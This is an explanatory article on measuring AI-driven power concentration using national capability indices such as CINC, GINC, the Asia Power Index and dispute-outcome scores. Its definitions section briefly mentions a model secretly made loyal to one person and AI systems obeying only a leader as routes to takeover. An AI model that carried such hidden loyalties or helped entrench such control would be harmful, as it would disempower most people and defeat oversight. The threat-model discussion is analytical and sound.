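# Measuring AI-Driven Concentration of Power: Lessons from National Capability Indices, Energy Accounts and State-Capacity Measures

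## What measuring power and its concentration involves

AI-driven concentration of power occurs when artificial intelligence shifts the ability to decide outcomes toward fewer people, companies or states. Telling whether this is happening, and how fast, requires measurement, and political scientists have long worked on the closely related problem of measuring national power. In the 1960s the Correlates of War Project, a group of researchers who study war with statistics, began to add up the soldiers, steel and population of the major powers. *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, the current version of the project's data, covers 1816 to 2022 and supplies the most widely used index of national strength, the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC). Other scholars have tracked energy use or tried to estimate what a government can get done. As AI spreads, further candidates for measurement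 are advanced chips, work that machines do in place of people, and the ability to make and carry out decisions with little human help.

Each of these quantities is a proxy for power, which researchers cannot measure directly. How good a proxy is depends on what power means, and the literature has a workable but disputed definition.

### Power, resources and success

Most definitions of power go back to the German sociologist Max Weber. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1922), Weber called power the probability that an actor in a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance", whether through money, office, charm, guns or any other means. Because this definition is so broad, Weber also defined a narrower concept, authority, as the probability that a given group of people will obey a given command. A big bank that can force other banks into a cartel has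 power over them, but it has authority only if its managers can send the other banks orders and expect obedience. Much of the influence that technology companies have over customers and governments resembles the bank's power in the cartel example and does not appear on an organization chart.

The American political scientist Robert Dahl turned Weber's probability into a formula. In *The Concept of Power* (1957), Dahl proposed that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. A man on a street corner who commands the passing drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, even though they all comply, because they would have kept right anyway. A policeman who sends them left at a crossing, when most would have driven straight on, does have power over them. The amount of power is the difference between two probabilities:

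M = p1 − p2

Here p1 is the chance that B does the thing if A acts, and p2 is the chance that B does it if A does nothing. Dahl imagined a student, Jones, who has one chance in a hundred of reading a certain book over the holidays. If a professor's threat to fail Jones raises that chance to 99 in a hundred, the professor's power over Jones's holiday reading is 0.98. Dahl called the professor's right to fail students the base of the power, the threat the means, and Jones's reading the scope. The base is "inert, passive" until someone exploits it.

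In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026), Imogen Stead and Hamish Hobbs adapt Weber's wording to define power as an actor's ability to secure outcomes it favors, including against resistance. A capability, by contrast, is a resource, such as soldiers, steel or chips, that can produce power in some circumstances.

The Vietnam War shows the problem with equating power with either success or resources. The United States had vastly greater resources than North Vietnam and still failed to achieve its goals. Kitchen (2026), in *Methods of National Power Analysis*, uses the case to illustrate what he calls the exercise fallacy, which equates power with success. It implies that the United States of the 1960s was less powerful than North Vietnam, which few people would accept. The vehicle fallacy instead equates power with the resources that produce it, and would have led an analyst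 to forecast an American victory. Kitchen compares a resource to a bottle of whiskey, which can make people drunk only if they drink it, and how drunk they get depends on the drinker and the company.

American resources did not produce the outcome the United States wanted. In *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979), Baldwin called such failures "the paradox of unrealized power" and compared two explanations. One is that the stronger side lacked the skill or will to use its resources well. The other, which Baldwin preferred, is that it held "a great bridge hand but happened to be playing poker", meaning that its resources were suited to a different task. For example, the ability to deter a nuclear attack on one's own territory is of little help in winning the loyalty of people in a distant country.

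If the first explanation is right, an analyst can keep the count of resources and add a term for skill or resolve, but if the second is right, no single count is enough, because a resource's value depends on who is trying to get whom to do what. Baldwin noted that neither oil nor uranium was a power resource before the nineteenth century, since nobody had a use for them. The second explanation fits Vietnam better, but it can't be proved wrong if analysts may redefine the contest after each surprise. Baldwin's remedy was to specify the contest before estimating anyone's strength in it.

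### Why analysts count resources anyway

Dahl's formula can't be used to measure power directly because it depends on p2, the chance that B would have acted the same way without A, which nobody observes on the occasion when A does act. Dahl and two colleagues tried to work around this by studying the United States Senate, one of the best-documented political bodies. Using votes from 1946 to 1954, they ranked 34 senators by how much a bill's chances of passing differed depending on whether each senator supported or opposed it. They had no systematic record of what senators did before a vote, so they treated the vote itself as evidence of the senator's earlier efforts. As a result, a senator who has no influence but guesses the winning side and joins it ranks near the top, which Dahl called the problem of the chameleon.

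The rankings also changed with the policy area. Senator McCarran was in the low-influence group on foreign policy but the high-influence group on taxes. Dahl doubted that any single scale could settle such comparisons. For example, a professor can get ten students to come to an examination on a Friday afternoon, and the New Haven police can keep about half of the students who would otherwise overstay their parking time from doing so. Dahl argued that we can't say which of them has more power unless we first decide that the two relationships are comparable.

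Measuring power is difficult even for 34 senators with public voting records. It is harder for some two hundred states, and a company that lobbies in private may leave almost no record. Resources are easier to measure because analysts can count them before a contest begins, in the same way for every actor, year after year. Dahl considered such studies indispensable, on the assumption that differences in the base of power tend to produce differences in what others do. The Correlates of War Project's *National Material Capabilities (NMC) Data Documentation* (2017) warns that "Power and material capabilities are not identical". The dataset was not designed to be the best predictor of success in diplomacy, crisis or war. It excludes political institutions, the legitimacy of the regime and the competence of its security officials because these affect how efficiently a state uses its resources.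 That choice is defensible, but it means that a resource count describes what a state could bring to a dispute, not how well it would do.

### Levels, shares and concentration

Counts of a resource can be used to measure level, share or concentration. An actor's level is the amount it has, and its share is that amount as a fraction of everyone's total. Concentration describes the whole distribution and is the degree to which few actors hold the total. If every country doubles its stock of chips, all the levels rise, but the shares and concentration stay the same.

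Shares and concentration are easier to mix up. Suppose twenty actors each hold 5 percent of some resource, and one grows to 10 percent while the other nineteen split the rest evenly. Its share has doubled, but by the standard formula the resource is now about as concentrated as it would be among nineteen equal actors, so it remains dispersed. Concentration can even fall while an actor's share rises. If a leader drops from 60 percent to 40 and a follower climbs from 10 to 30, the follower has tripled its share, yet the total is more evenly spread than before. Readers therefore cannot infer a change in concentration from headlines about a country or company "gaining ground" unless they know which actors lost share.

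In real data, the number of actors also changes. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), which charts business ties between companies, finds that AI compute and hardware are as concentrated as a market of about 18 equal companies. Concentration rose between December 2022 and June 2026 even though more companies entered, because activity grew faster at the largest companies than at smaller ones. A market of 18 equal companies would be fairly dispersed, so in this case the rise in concentration is more informative than its level.

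*Power and Control in Complex Networks* (2026), a review of concentration measures, notes that some of them track what the largest holders have accumulated but reveal little about how the rest is divided. Position can also matter as much as quantity. Kitchen counts the dollar's central place in world payments as a form of concentrated power, alongside numerical leads such as the American lead in military aircraft.

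### Acquisition, disempowerment and entrenchment

Stead and Hobbs define extreme AI-driven power concentration as a scenario in which AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, that actor or group uses the power to severely disempower a majority of people, and the disempowerment becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A high market share alone would not meet this definition, nor would a dictatorship that used AI to seize total control but fell ten years later. *Extreme power concentration*, an overview by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, also centers on most people losing any meaningful say in decisions that shape their lives. However, it treats self-reinforcement as a likely result, while Stead and Hobbs make it part of the definition.

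Resource counts work best for measuring acquisition, especially of hardware. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83 percent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of global AI compute, the computing capacity used to develop and run AI. But they also list routes to power that would not change these figures. One laboratory's systems might improve themselves rapidly and leave every rival behind. Someone might steal a model, or secretly make it loyal to one person. A government might combine quite ordinary AI with an existing secret police.

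Disempowerment is harder to measure. Its economic form leaves some traces, such as in the share of national income that goes to wages. Its political form might be a coup, or surveillance that makes opposition too dangerous. Detecting it requires checking whether people can still vote a government out, win a case against it, or publish what it would rather hide. In Dahl's account of power as a relation, these belong to the responses of those subject to power, not the resources of those who hold it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that concentration alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, and that an argument for it must also explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail.

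Counts describe the present, so they cannot fully measure entrenchment, which concerns the future. Counts over many years can show that a lead has lasted, but not whether rivals were unable to close the gap or had not yet tried. Some of the mechanisms that Stead and Hobbs describe can still be partly measured. One is human redundancy. People have kept a stake in their societies because rulers and employers needed their labor, military service and cooperation, and automation could remove that need. Researchers can try to estimate how much work machines have taken over.

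### Between states, between companies, and inside each

Concentration also depends on which actors one compares. A chip in a Virginia data center counts toward the American total in a comparison of countries, and toward its owner's total in a comparison of companies. Within that company, or within the government, the chip adds to the power of whoever can direct its use.

Concentration of power can fall between states while it rises within them. This would happen if a second country caught up with the United States in AI while the leader of each country came to govern through AI systems that obey only the leader. Concentration can also rise at both levels. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, discusses such a case in an interview with 80,000 Hours. The United States comes to dominate the world and elections continue, but a few oligarchs settle foreign policy and investment behind the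 scenes, while voters content with their growing wealth choose whoever offers the best handouts. An index of national power would rise with American dominance, but it would be just as high if American voters had kept full control.

The levels also affect one another, so an analyst cannot pick one and ignore the rest. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, describes how a state with jurisdiction over the central companies in a network can deny adversaries access or collect information from what flows through it. For effects in the other direction, from firms to states, it cites the economist Luigi Zingales, who argues that a firm that dominates its market has both the means and the incentive to seek political influence. Treating companies as separate can also mislead, since two apparent rivals may have the same ultimate owner.

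National indices only compare states with one another. As Kitchen explains, international relations scholars devised them to study the balance of power, a body of theory in which states respond to one another's total strength. For that reason, the Correlates of War Project counts troops under the command of a national government and excludes insurgents, so its data on Vietnam include the North's regular army but not the southern guerrillas who fought alongside it. The data also do not show who inside a state controls the army. A state can use soldiers against other states, but its ruler also needs their obedience. Weber observed that ruling a large number of people normally requires a reliable staff. Stead and Hobbs add that generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials can turn on a head of state, as boards and senior executives can on the head of a company. An index built to compare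 states counts soldiers as strength but does not measure how much they limit the ruler's power.

### Four questions for any measure

These distinctions lead to four questions that apply equally to a steel statistic and a chip count.

1. What does it count? Military spending often stands in for military strength, but Kitchen points out that cost overruns, veterans' pensions and corruption can all raise spending without adding any capability. Revised statistics can have a similar effect. When Nigeria updated the basis of its national accounts in 2014, its GDP grew by 89 percent overnight, and no serious scholar thought the country had become almost twice as powerful.

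2. Whose is it? The answer may be a state, a company or a person, and it may refer to making, selling, owning or using. The figures for TSMC, Nvidia and the three cloud companies all describe concentration in AI hardware, but the first concerns who makes the chips, the second who sells them and the third who controls the resulting capacity.

3. What have researchers tested it against? A ranking that merely looks plausible has passed no test. Tellis and colleagues (2000), in *Measuring National Power in the Postindustrial Age*, recalled that some aggregate indicators had classed the Soviet Union and Iraq as significant powers. The first then collapsed from within, and the second proved ineffectual in war. A useful test needs outcomes that someone recorded independently of the measure.

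4. Does AI break the link between the proxy and power? Population and troop numbers have tracked power partly because governments needed people to produce, fight and administer. Suppose a ruler replaces half the army with machines that obey one person. The count of military personnel falls by half, although the state may be no weaker abroad and the ruler has fewer soldiers left at home who could refuse an order.

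## Composite indices of national resources

The Composite Index of National Capability (CINC) combines measures of a country's population, industry and armed forces into one number between 0 and 1. A score of 0.14 means that the country's shares of the world totals of six resources average 14 percent. J. David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey introduced the index in a 1972 study of war among the major powers, and their successors at the Correlates of War Project have extended it to every state in the international system.

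### How the score is calculated

The six resources come in pairs. Total and urban population represent a country's demographic weight, energy consumption and iron and steel production represent its industry, and military spending and personnel represent its armed forces. Urban population originally meant people living in cities of more than 100,000. The project measures energy consumption by converting all the coal, oil, gas and electricity a country uses into the equivalent tons of coal.

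Even counting soldiers requires many decisions about whom to include. Our World in Data's *Military personnel* (2026) reproduces the rules for version 7.0, released in February 2026. The project counts troops that a national government holds ready for combat against foreign enemies on January 1, so a mobilization that begins in March and ends in November does not affect the count. The project excludes reserves. It also excludes border guards and gendarmes, even where a country has no other forces, as in Switzerland and Costa Rica. It includes a police force under military command if that force's duties include fighting abroad.

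With the raw figures in hand, the project adds up each resource across all states for the year, divides each state's figure by that total, and averages the six shares:

CINC = (1/6) × Σ (x_k / X_k)

Here x_k is the state's amount of resource k and X_k is the amount held by all states together. The Correlates of War Project illustrates the division with a state that has 300,000 soldiers in a year when all states have 20 million. Its share is 300,000 / 20,000,000 = 0.015. In a second illustration, a state has shares of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.076, and therefore scores

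(0.01 + 0.02 + 0.02 + 0.03 + 0.03 + 0.076) / 6 = 0.031

A reader who sees only the 0.031 cannot tell that this state's largest share is more than seven times its smallest.

When a figure is missing, the project averages the state's remaining shares. The state in the second illustration would score 0.022 if the figure for its strongest resource were missing, and 0.035 if the missing figure were for its weakest. In 2017 the project counted all six figures in about 83 percent of the yearly entries and five in nearly 14 percent. A missing figure is also left out of the world total, which makes every other state's share of that resource slightly too high.

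Errors spread in the same way. A typing mistake in one release gave Russia 15.2 million soldiers in 2000 instead of about 1 million. The Correlates of War Project reports that correcting this entry, one of about 72,000, lowered Russia's score from 0.11 to 0.05. The mistake had also inflated the world total, which lowered the score of every other country with an army.

### American and Chinese scores

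Miller's *add_nmc()*, the manual page for a software tool that conflict researchers use, lists American figures from a release that predates version 7.0. The United States scored 0.040 in 1816, when it had 17,000 soldiers and made 80,000 tons of iron. By 1823 its population had grown by more than a fifth, but the government had cut the army to 11,000 and military spending by over two-thirds, and the score had fallen to 0.033. By 1920 the country was a major industrial power and scored 0.290, but its score fell to 0.240 by 1929 despite a decade of strong growth.

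| United States | 1920 | 1929 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total population (millions) | 106.5 | 121.8 | +14% |
| Urban population (millions) | 27.4 | 35.3 | +29% |
| Iron and steel (million tons) | 42.8 | 57.3 | +34% |
| Energy (million tons of coal equivalent) | 743.8 | 903.1 | +21% |
| Military spending ($ million) | 1,657 | 701 | −58% |
| Military personnel (thousands) | 343 | 255 | −26% |
| CINC score | 0.290 | 0.240 | −17% |

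Disarmament after the First World War explains part of the fall, and growth abroad explains much of the rest. The two causes are easiest to separate between 1926 and 1927, when the score dropped from 0.263 to 0.239. American population, city-dwellers, soldiers and military spending all rose that year, while steel output fell 7 percent and energy use fell 1 percent. Because the score is the average of six shares, a drop of 0.024 means that the shares fell by a total of about 0.144. If nothing had changed abroad, the declines in American steel and energy could have accounted for at most 0.021 of that, whatever the country's starting shares. The remaining six-sevenths or so came from larger totals elsewhere, either because other states grew or because the project had figures for more of them.

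By 2007 the American score was 0.142, less than half its 1920 level, and China led the world with 0.199. India followed with 0.073, Japan with 0.043 and Russia with 0.039. China's lead reflects a very large population, the biggest army and the biggest steel industry. The United States was far ahead in military spending, but the index weights its components equally, so even a country responsible for half of the world's military spending would get only 0.083 from it.

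Small changes in the recent scores deserve little trust because the underlying data sources changed. From 2002 the project switched its urban figures to United Nations data on "urban agglomeration", and it warns that this may have changed values significantly between 2001 and 2002. For 2017 onward, version 7.0 uses a different vintage of population data. Our World in Data's *Military personnel as a share of total population* (2026) cautions that this can produce a small jump in the military share between 2016 and 2017 even where the number of soldiers stayed the same.

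### Why these six resources, and why equal weights

Singer, Bremer and Stuckey wanted to know how the distribution of capability among the major powers related to war between 1820 and 1965. For this they needed comparable shares for every power, year after year, from which they could work out how unequal the distribution was and how quickly it was shifting. *Kantian fractionalization predicts the conflict propensity of the international system* (2014), a much later statistical study of conflict, still uses their measure of shifts:

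MOVE = Σ |s(t−1) − s(t)| / (2 × (1 − s_min))

Here s(t) is a state's share of capabilities in year t, and s_min is the smallest share in that year. The numerator adds up every gain and loss. Each transfer appears in it twice, as one state's loss and another's gain, so the formula divides by 2. The last term makes 1 the highest possible value. If three states go from shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to shares of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the gains and losses add up to 0.2, and MOVE is 0.2 / 1.6 = 0.125.

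An index with this purpose can be wrong about individual countries and still be useful, as long as its errors are unrelated to when wars break out. But it must be consistent over time. The Correlates of War Project therefore chose indicators that were meaningful in any given year and meant roughly the same thing in 1816 as in the present. It also wanted them to cover what scholars broadly agreed were the main components of material strength, which it took to be people, industry and arms.

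That ruled out some factors that plainly matter. An island is easier to defend than a landlocked country, but the project left out location because its value depends on a country's neighbors, which makes it a property of pairs of states rather than of a single state. The project also left out natural resources, such as farmland, reasoning that the chosen indicators already reflect them to a considerable extent.

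The project presents the equal weights as a step in the calculation and does not argue for them there. Their merit is that none of the three dimensions (people, industry and arms) dominates, since each has two indicators. The project does discuss its decision to count a soldier or a ton of steel the same in every country. It calls this assumption "sometimes questionable" and adds that weighting countries differently would have raised questions it "was not ready to address".

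Kitchen objects that no set of weights could be correct, because there is no common standard for comparing soldiers with steel. Adding them up would make sense if states could easily convert one into the other, or if world politics revolved around a single kind of contest that analysts could use to set the weights. Neither is true, so Kitchen considers the choice of variables and weights essentially arbitrary and says that index builders rely on a subjective "smell test" to decide whether the results look right.

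Defenders of CINC can answer that the choice of measure rarely matters. *The Balance of Power and War*, an online textbook chapter, argues that swapping one common measure of power for another is unlikely to change a study's results very much, because the measures correlate with one another. It adds that researchers should report any case where their findings do change. CINC was also stable when the project rebuilt its energy series from scratch for version 3.0. The new scores had a correlation of 0.99 with the old ones.

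This answer works well for studies that cover all states over many years, but much less well for comparing two leading powers. China's score in 2007 was more than 120 times Bolivia's, and any sensible index would rank China above Bolivia. Gaps of that size dominate a correlation across some two hundred countries, so two indices can correlate almost perfectly and still rank China and the United States in opposite orders.

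### Industrial indicators after the industrial age

Steel production was a good indicator of national capability in the century when steel went into railways, battleships and guns. Now, a country that moves from steelmaking into software or aircraft design lowers its CINC score, even though its capability may well be growing. Counts of military personnel have a similar problem, because a small force with precise weapons can do what once took a large army. Computing hardware affects the score only indirectly, through data centers' electricity use and military spending on hardware. The obvious fix would be to add compute as a seventh indicator.

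Military spending is at least relevant in every era, but it measures only a year's purchases and, as Kitchen observes, ignores weapons bought in earlier years. Two navies with equal budgets score the same even if one already has a large fleet and the other is starting from nothing.

The project replies that long comparisons need uniform series. If it replaced steel with semiconductors in 1980, nobody could tell whether a change in a country's score that year came from the country or from the new indicator. The project concedes that whether to keep the same series for nearly two centuries is still an open empirical question. Correlates of War's data sets now also include a record of when states acquired each of 31 arms technologies, from percussion-lock muskets to armed drones, between 1816 and 2023, but CINC does not use it. The need for uniform series justifies using steel to compare 1850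 with 1950, but not to track a technology that has spread in the past five years.

### Scores that contradict common judgment

Few historians would accept that the United States was twice as powerful in 1920 as in 2007, as the scores imply. In 1920 it had 343,000 soldiers and was staying out of the League of Nations. By 2007 it had allies and bases on several continents and the world's most advanced armed forces. The scores reflect the exceptionally large American share of world industry just after the First World War, but they are misleading as a history of American power, which grew over the period while the scores fell.

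The 2007 scores also put China 40 percent ahead of the United States, although most observers at the time still regarded the United States as the only superpower. *Measuring and Forecasting the Rise of China* (Moyer, Meisel and Matthews, 2022) reports that some scholars think China has already overtaken the United States in relative capabilities, while others think it unlikely to do so this century. The paper proposes its own multidimensional measure and presents forecasts under 29 scenarios.

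North Korea ranked sixteenth on CINC in 2007, ahead of Canada, Spain and Australia. Israel, which has repeatedly defeated larger neighbors, ranked forty-sixth, with little more than a quarter of North Korea's score. Eritrea scored slightly higher than Finland. North Korea and Eritrea both keep very large armies for their size, and CINC counts soldiers without adjusting for training or equipment. It also doesn't subtract what a large population consumes. Michael Beckley's proposal to measure net power, described in The Strategy Bridge's *The Topography of Geopolitics*, is based on this second objection.

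The project never meant CINC to predict winners, and it says evidence is mounting that capabilities and success "differ in important ways". Israel's victories in war therefore don't count against the index. The ranking of North Korea and Canada is harder to defend because it is doubtful even as a measure of material resources. It depends on giving a share of the world's soldiers exactly the same weight as an equal share of its energy or steel.

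### When other states enter or leave the comparison

CINC has another defect that better indicators would not fix. A state's score is an average of its shares of world totals, so it changes whenever those totals change, including when states join or leave the group. A newcomer can shrink the existing members' scores by different proportions and so reverse their order.

In a hypothetical world with two states, A and B, an index has two indicators, soldiers and steel. A has 60 soldiers and 45 tons of steel, and B has 40 soldiers and 55 tons.

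- A scores (60/100 + 45/100) / 2 = 0.525.
- B scores (40/100 + 55/100) / 2 = 0.475.

A is ahead. A third state, C, then joins with 300 soldiers and no steel. The world now has 400 soldiers but still has 100 tons of steel.

- A scores (60/400 + 45/100) / 2 = 0.300.
- B scores (40/400 + 55/100) / 2 = 0.325.

B has overtaken A, although neither country's number of soldiers or tons of steel has changed. C's arrival reduced A's lead in soldiers from 20 percentage points to 5 but left B's 10-point lead in steel unchanged. In effect, each soldier's weight is one divided by the world's total number of soldiers, so the weights change from year to year even though the formula gives soldiers and steel equal weight.

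Actual newcomers have often resembled C. The project usually excluded separately administered colonial forces, such as the Indian army, from the colonial power's total. When India became independent, it entered the data as a state with a vast population and many soldiers but comparatively little steel.

Kadera and Sorokin (2004), in *Measuring national power*, proved mathematically that changes in the comparison group create errors of this kind, as earlier critics had suspected, and then looked for them in data on the major powers. They used power transition theory, which holds that war is most likely when a rising state catches up with the leading one, and so depends on dating the overtaking correctly. CINC showed transitions that had not happened and missed others that had. It also got the timing and size of some transitions wrong and produced false relationships between transitions and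 conflict. These false relationships are the most damaging finding, because Singer and his colleagues built the index to study the causes of war, and here its errors were related to the wars.

Kadera and Sorokin's remedy is the Geometric Indicator of National Capabilities (GINC), which multiplies the shares and takes a root instead of adding them and dividing. With two indicators, the score is the square root of the product:

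- Before C joins, A scores √(0.60 × 0.45) = 0.520 and B scores √(0.40 × 0.55) = 0.469.
- After C joins, A scores √(0.15 × 0.45) = 0.260 and B scores √(0.10 × 0.55) = 0.235.

Both scores have halved, but A remains about 11 percent ahead. The newcomer quadruples the world total of soldiers used to calculate both scores, so the ratio of A's score to B's does not change.

The remedy has drawbacks. C has no steel, so a plain geometric mean would give it a score of zero even though it has three-quarters of the world's soldiers. Countries without a steel industry or a regular army would also score zero. The scores also no longer add up to 1, which makes it harder to work out how much of a total the leaders hold. Kadera and Sorokin make a convincing case for using GINC to compare pairs of states. A report that one country has passed another on CINC could be an effect of third parties unless an analyst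 has checked it with a measure of this kind.

### Comprehensive National Power and the Asia Power Index

Chinese scholars drew on CINC and other Western formulas when they developed the idea of Comprehensive National Power (*zonghe guoli*) in the 1980s. The term covers a family of calculations that combine many indicators into one number for a country's overall strength. These include political and cultural factors, which CINC leaves out, as well as military and economic resources. This answers the complaint that soldiers and steel are only part of power, but it requires researchers to quantify factors that have no obvious unit and decide how much weight to give each.

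The concept also entered official documents in 1992, and official use carries a risk that scholarly use largely avoids. Kitchen warns that when a score serves as both the assessment and the reason to act, raising the score can become the aim of policy. During the Vietnam War, the American defense secretary Robert McNamara judged progress partly by counts of enemy dead, which had perverse effects on the military's behavior. Similarly, a government that made CINC its target could raise its score by producing unneeded steel.

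The Lowy Institute, an Australian research organization, has published its Asia Power Index since 2018. The index covers 26 countries with a stake in the Indo-Pacific and combines 131 indicators into eight measures.

| Measure | Weight |
|---|---|
| Economic capability | 17.5% |
| Military capability | 17.5% |
| Resilience | 10% |
| Future resources | 10% |
| Economic relationships | 15% |
| Defense networks | 10% |
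| Diplomatic influence | 10% |
| Cultural influence | 10% |

The institute classes the first four measures, with 55 percent of the weight, as resources and the other four as influence. Including influence helps with cases that CINC handles badly. Singapore had less than a quarter of Indonesia's CINC score in 2007 but ranks above it in Lowy's 2025 edition, by 26.8 points to 22.5, which few people who follow the region's trade and diplomacy would find strange. The drawback is that influence is partly a result of using resources well. A score that adds the two cannot show whether a country's resources are producing influence, because a rise in either has the same effect on the total.

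In the 2025 edition, the United States leads with 80.5 points, followed by China with 73.7, India with 40.0, Japan with 38.8 and Russia with 32.1. The scores are points on a scale, not shares of a total, so one country can gain without any other losing.

The *2025 Southeast Asia Eleven Nations Influence Index Report* (2025), which presents a rival index, criticizes Lowy's and similar indices for often relying on expert scoring or institution-assigned weights, and for lacking transparency. Lowy does publish its weights, so readers can work out how much depends on them. If Lowy moved ten percentage points of weight from one measure to another, the American lead over China would disappear only if the American advantage on the first measure and the Chinese advantage on the second added up to 68 points. That is a large gap, so modest changes in the weights would probably not reverse the order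 of the top two.

India and Japan are 1.2 points apart, and the same shift would reverse their order if their respective advantages totalled just over 12 points. Lowy calls countries with at least 40 points "major powers" and those below "middle powers". India is at that threshold and Japan is just below it, so a small disagreement about how much weight to give cultural influence could decide which of them counts as a major power.

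## How well the indices predict wars and disputes

Scholars have mostly tested their measures of power against the record of armed conflict, because arguing over weights cannot settle whether India should rank above Japan. The Correlates of War Project has recorded two centuries of interstate wars, which by its definition involve at least 1,000 battle deaths, and of militarized disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. If a measure captures power, the state with the higher score should win more often than it would by chance. Only conflicts for which two measures predict different winners can show which measure is better.

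### Wars and lesser disputes

Henderson and Bayer (2018), in *Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets*, compared military capabilities, wealth and democracy as sources of victory in interstate wars. In simple tables of who won, states with greater military capabilities were more likely to win, whether or not they were also wealthier or democratic, and democracies did marginally better than wealthier states. They then used probit analysis, which estimates how much each factor changes the chance of victory while holding the others constant, and found that all three helped. But rich countries are often democracies and can afford more arms, so with few wars to study, it is hard to be sure how much each factor contributes by itself.

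Capabilities seem much less useful for predicting outcomes in the larger set of militarized disputes. Researchers usually compare two states with the capability ratio, which is one state's CINC score divided by the sum of both scores. With the 2007 figures, China's ratio against Japan is 0.199 / (0.199 + 0.043) = 0.82. *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (Carroll and Kenkel 2019) found that this ratio is "barely better than random guessing" at predicting how disputes end.

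The two results can both be true because the stronger state in a dispute often cares too little to press its advantage. Most disputes end in stalemate. For example, a patrol boat seizes a foreign trawler, the other government protests, and neither side gives way or escalates. Knowing which state is stronger therefore doesn't help much in predicting whether a dispute will end in victory or stalemate. In a war, both sides have usually committed enough for their resources to affect the outcome.

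The ratio also discards information. Suppose two states have these shares of the world's resources:

| Share of world total | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Total population | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Urban population | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Iron and steel | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Energy | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Military spending | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Military personnel | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| CINC score | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The capability ratio between A and B is 0.5, the same as for two identical states. Yet B spends twenty times as much per soldier as A and has several times as much industry. Most officers would expect B to do better in a naval clash, but might prefer A's position in a long occupation.

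### Learning the weights from past disputes

Carroll and Kenkel kept the six components separate. They trained a machine-learning model on both states' components and the results of past disputes, so that it could find which combinations tended to go with victory. The model is an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several statistical methods. Its output is the Dispute Outcome Expectations (DOE) score, which *The Balance of Power and War* describes as the probability that A wins if A and B fight. The score therefore applies to a pair of states, as power does in Dahl's definition, so A can have a high score against one opponent and a low one against another.

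Carroll and Kenkel report that the DOE score is an order of magnitude better than the capability ratio at predicting dispute outcomes. That is a large gain, but the ratio predicts very little to begin with. If guessing without any knowledge of the two states produced 100 units of error and the ratio reduced this to 98, a score that achieved ten times the reduction would still leave 80. Part of the remaining error presumably comes from resolve, allies, geography and the issue at stake, none of which are among the six components.

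Since both measures use the same underlying data, much of the ratio's failure must come from how it combines that data. This partly answers Kitchen's objection that no set of weights could be correct. Carroll and Kenkel chose a particular contest, the militarized dispute, and estimated the weights for it from the historical record, which is close to what Baldwin recommended. However, the weights apply only to that contest. The score also has no simple formula, so a reader cannot work out by hand how much another million tons of steel would add.

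Carroll and Kenkel reran 18 published studies that had controlled for power in analyzing pairs of states, replacing the standard measure with the DOE score. The change usually improved the fit both to the data used for estimation and to data held back from it. They checked the held-back data because flexible models can fit noise in the data they are trained on and then fail on new cases.

Another replication used the DOE score to re-examine a 2008 study by Reed and colleagues of how the risk of conflict depends on the match between a state's power and the benefits it gets from the existing order, such as territory or influence. With the DOE score, conflict is always most likely when the state with the fewest benefits has a preponderance of power, contrary to the study's conclusions. The choice of measure can therefore change the answer to an important question, even though different measures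 of power correlate closely.

### Who starts a conflict

A measure could also help predict whether two states will fight at all. *The Balance of Power and War* runs a simple test of this with CINC scores for pairs of states from 1816 to 2014. The test accounts for whether the two states are neighbors, how far apart their capitals are, whether a major power is involved and how long they have been at peace.

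The stronger state in a pair is more likely to start a confrontation, but confrontations are less likely to begin between unequal states than between evenly matched ones. Both findings can hold if unequal states fight less often and the stronger side usually starts the fights that do occur. The chapter treats the findings as support for two opposing theories, one in which equality keeps the peace and another in which it invites war.

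An advantage in CINC score has little practical effect on whether a state starts a confrontation. The published estimates imply that a tenfold advantage raises the odds by about 21 percent, while being neighbors, by land or across a stretch of sea, multiplies them by about 23. A government worried about an attack would therefore learn more from knowing which states are its neighbors than from a power index.

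Leaders also act on their own beliefs about the balance of power, which may differ from any scholar's estimate. A measure that accurately predicts who would win a war could therefore still be poor at predicting which states will fight.

### Measuring armed force alone

CINC includes steel production and urban population because a state might turn them to military use. Mark Souva's *Material Military Power* (2023) measures each country's military power, rather than its overall strength, for every year from 1865 to 2019.

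The argument for using a military measure to predict battles is that a test works best when the measure and the outcome concern the same thing. Battles test armed forces, so poor predictions are evidence against a military measure, whereas defenders of a broad index can reply that it was meant to measure something else. A military measure also avoids crediting a country for a large population that it never arms.

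A measure of military forces alone works less well for long wars. The United States had a small army in 1939 but was supplying much of the Allied side with weapons a few years later. An observer could have anticipated this from its steel production, but not from the size of its forces. A military measure would have a similar weakness with AI. It would include autonomous weapons once armed forces acquired them, but not the data centers and factories that made a rapid build-up possible.

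### Subtracting the cost of people

Michael Beckley, an American political scientist, objected that the standard measures do not subtract what a large population consumes. In the article *The Power of Nations* (2018) and the book *Unrivaled* (2018), Beckley proposed counting net resources, meaning what a state has left after paying to feed, police and protect its people and provide them with services. The argument applies most strongly to China, whose economy, according to Beckley, also has to support loss-making companies and pay for cleaning up pollution.

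A full balance sheet would list every asset and every cost, which is impossible for most countries over two centuries. Beckley therefore used a proxy:

Net resources ≈ GDP × (GDP / population)

GDP measures the size of a country's economy, and GDP per capita is a proxy for how efficiently the country turns resources into usable strength, including military strength, because a poor country consumes most of what it produces.

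Suppose states A and B each have a GDP of $2 trillion, but A has 50 million people and B has 500 million. A's GDP per capita is $40,000 and B's is $4,000, so A scores ten times as high. GDP alone would rate them equal, and CINC would count B's larger population in its favor.

A related measure, the surplus domestic product of Anders, Fariss and Markowitz (2020), gives a very different answer. As *The Balance of Power and War* explains, it subtracts from GDP the minimum needed to keep the population alive. If that minimum is $1,000 a person per year, the results are as follows:

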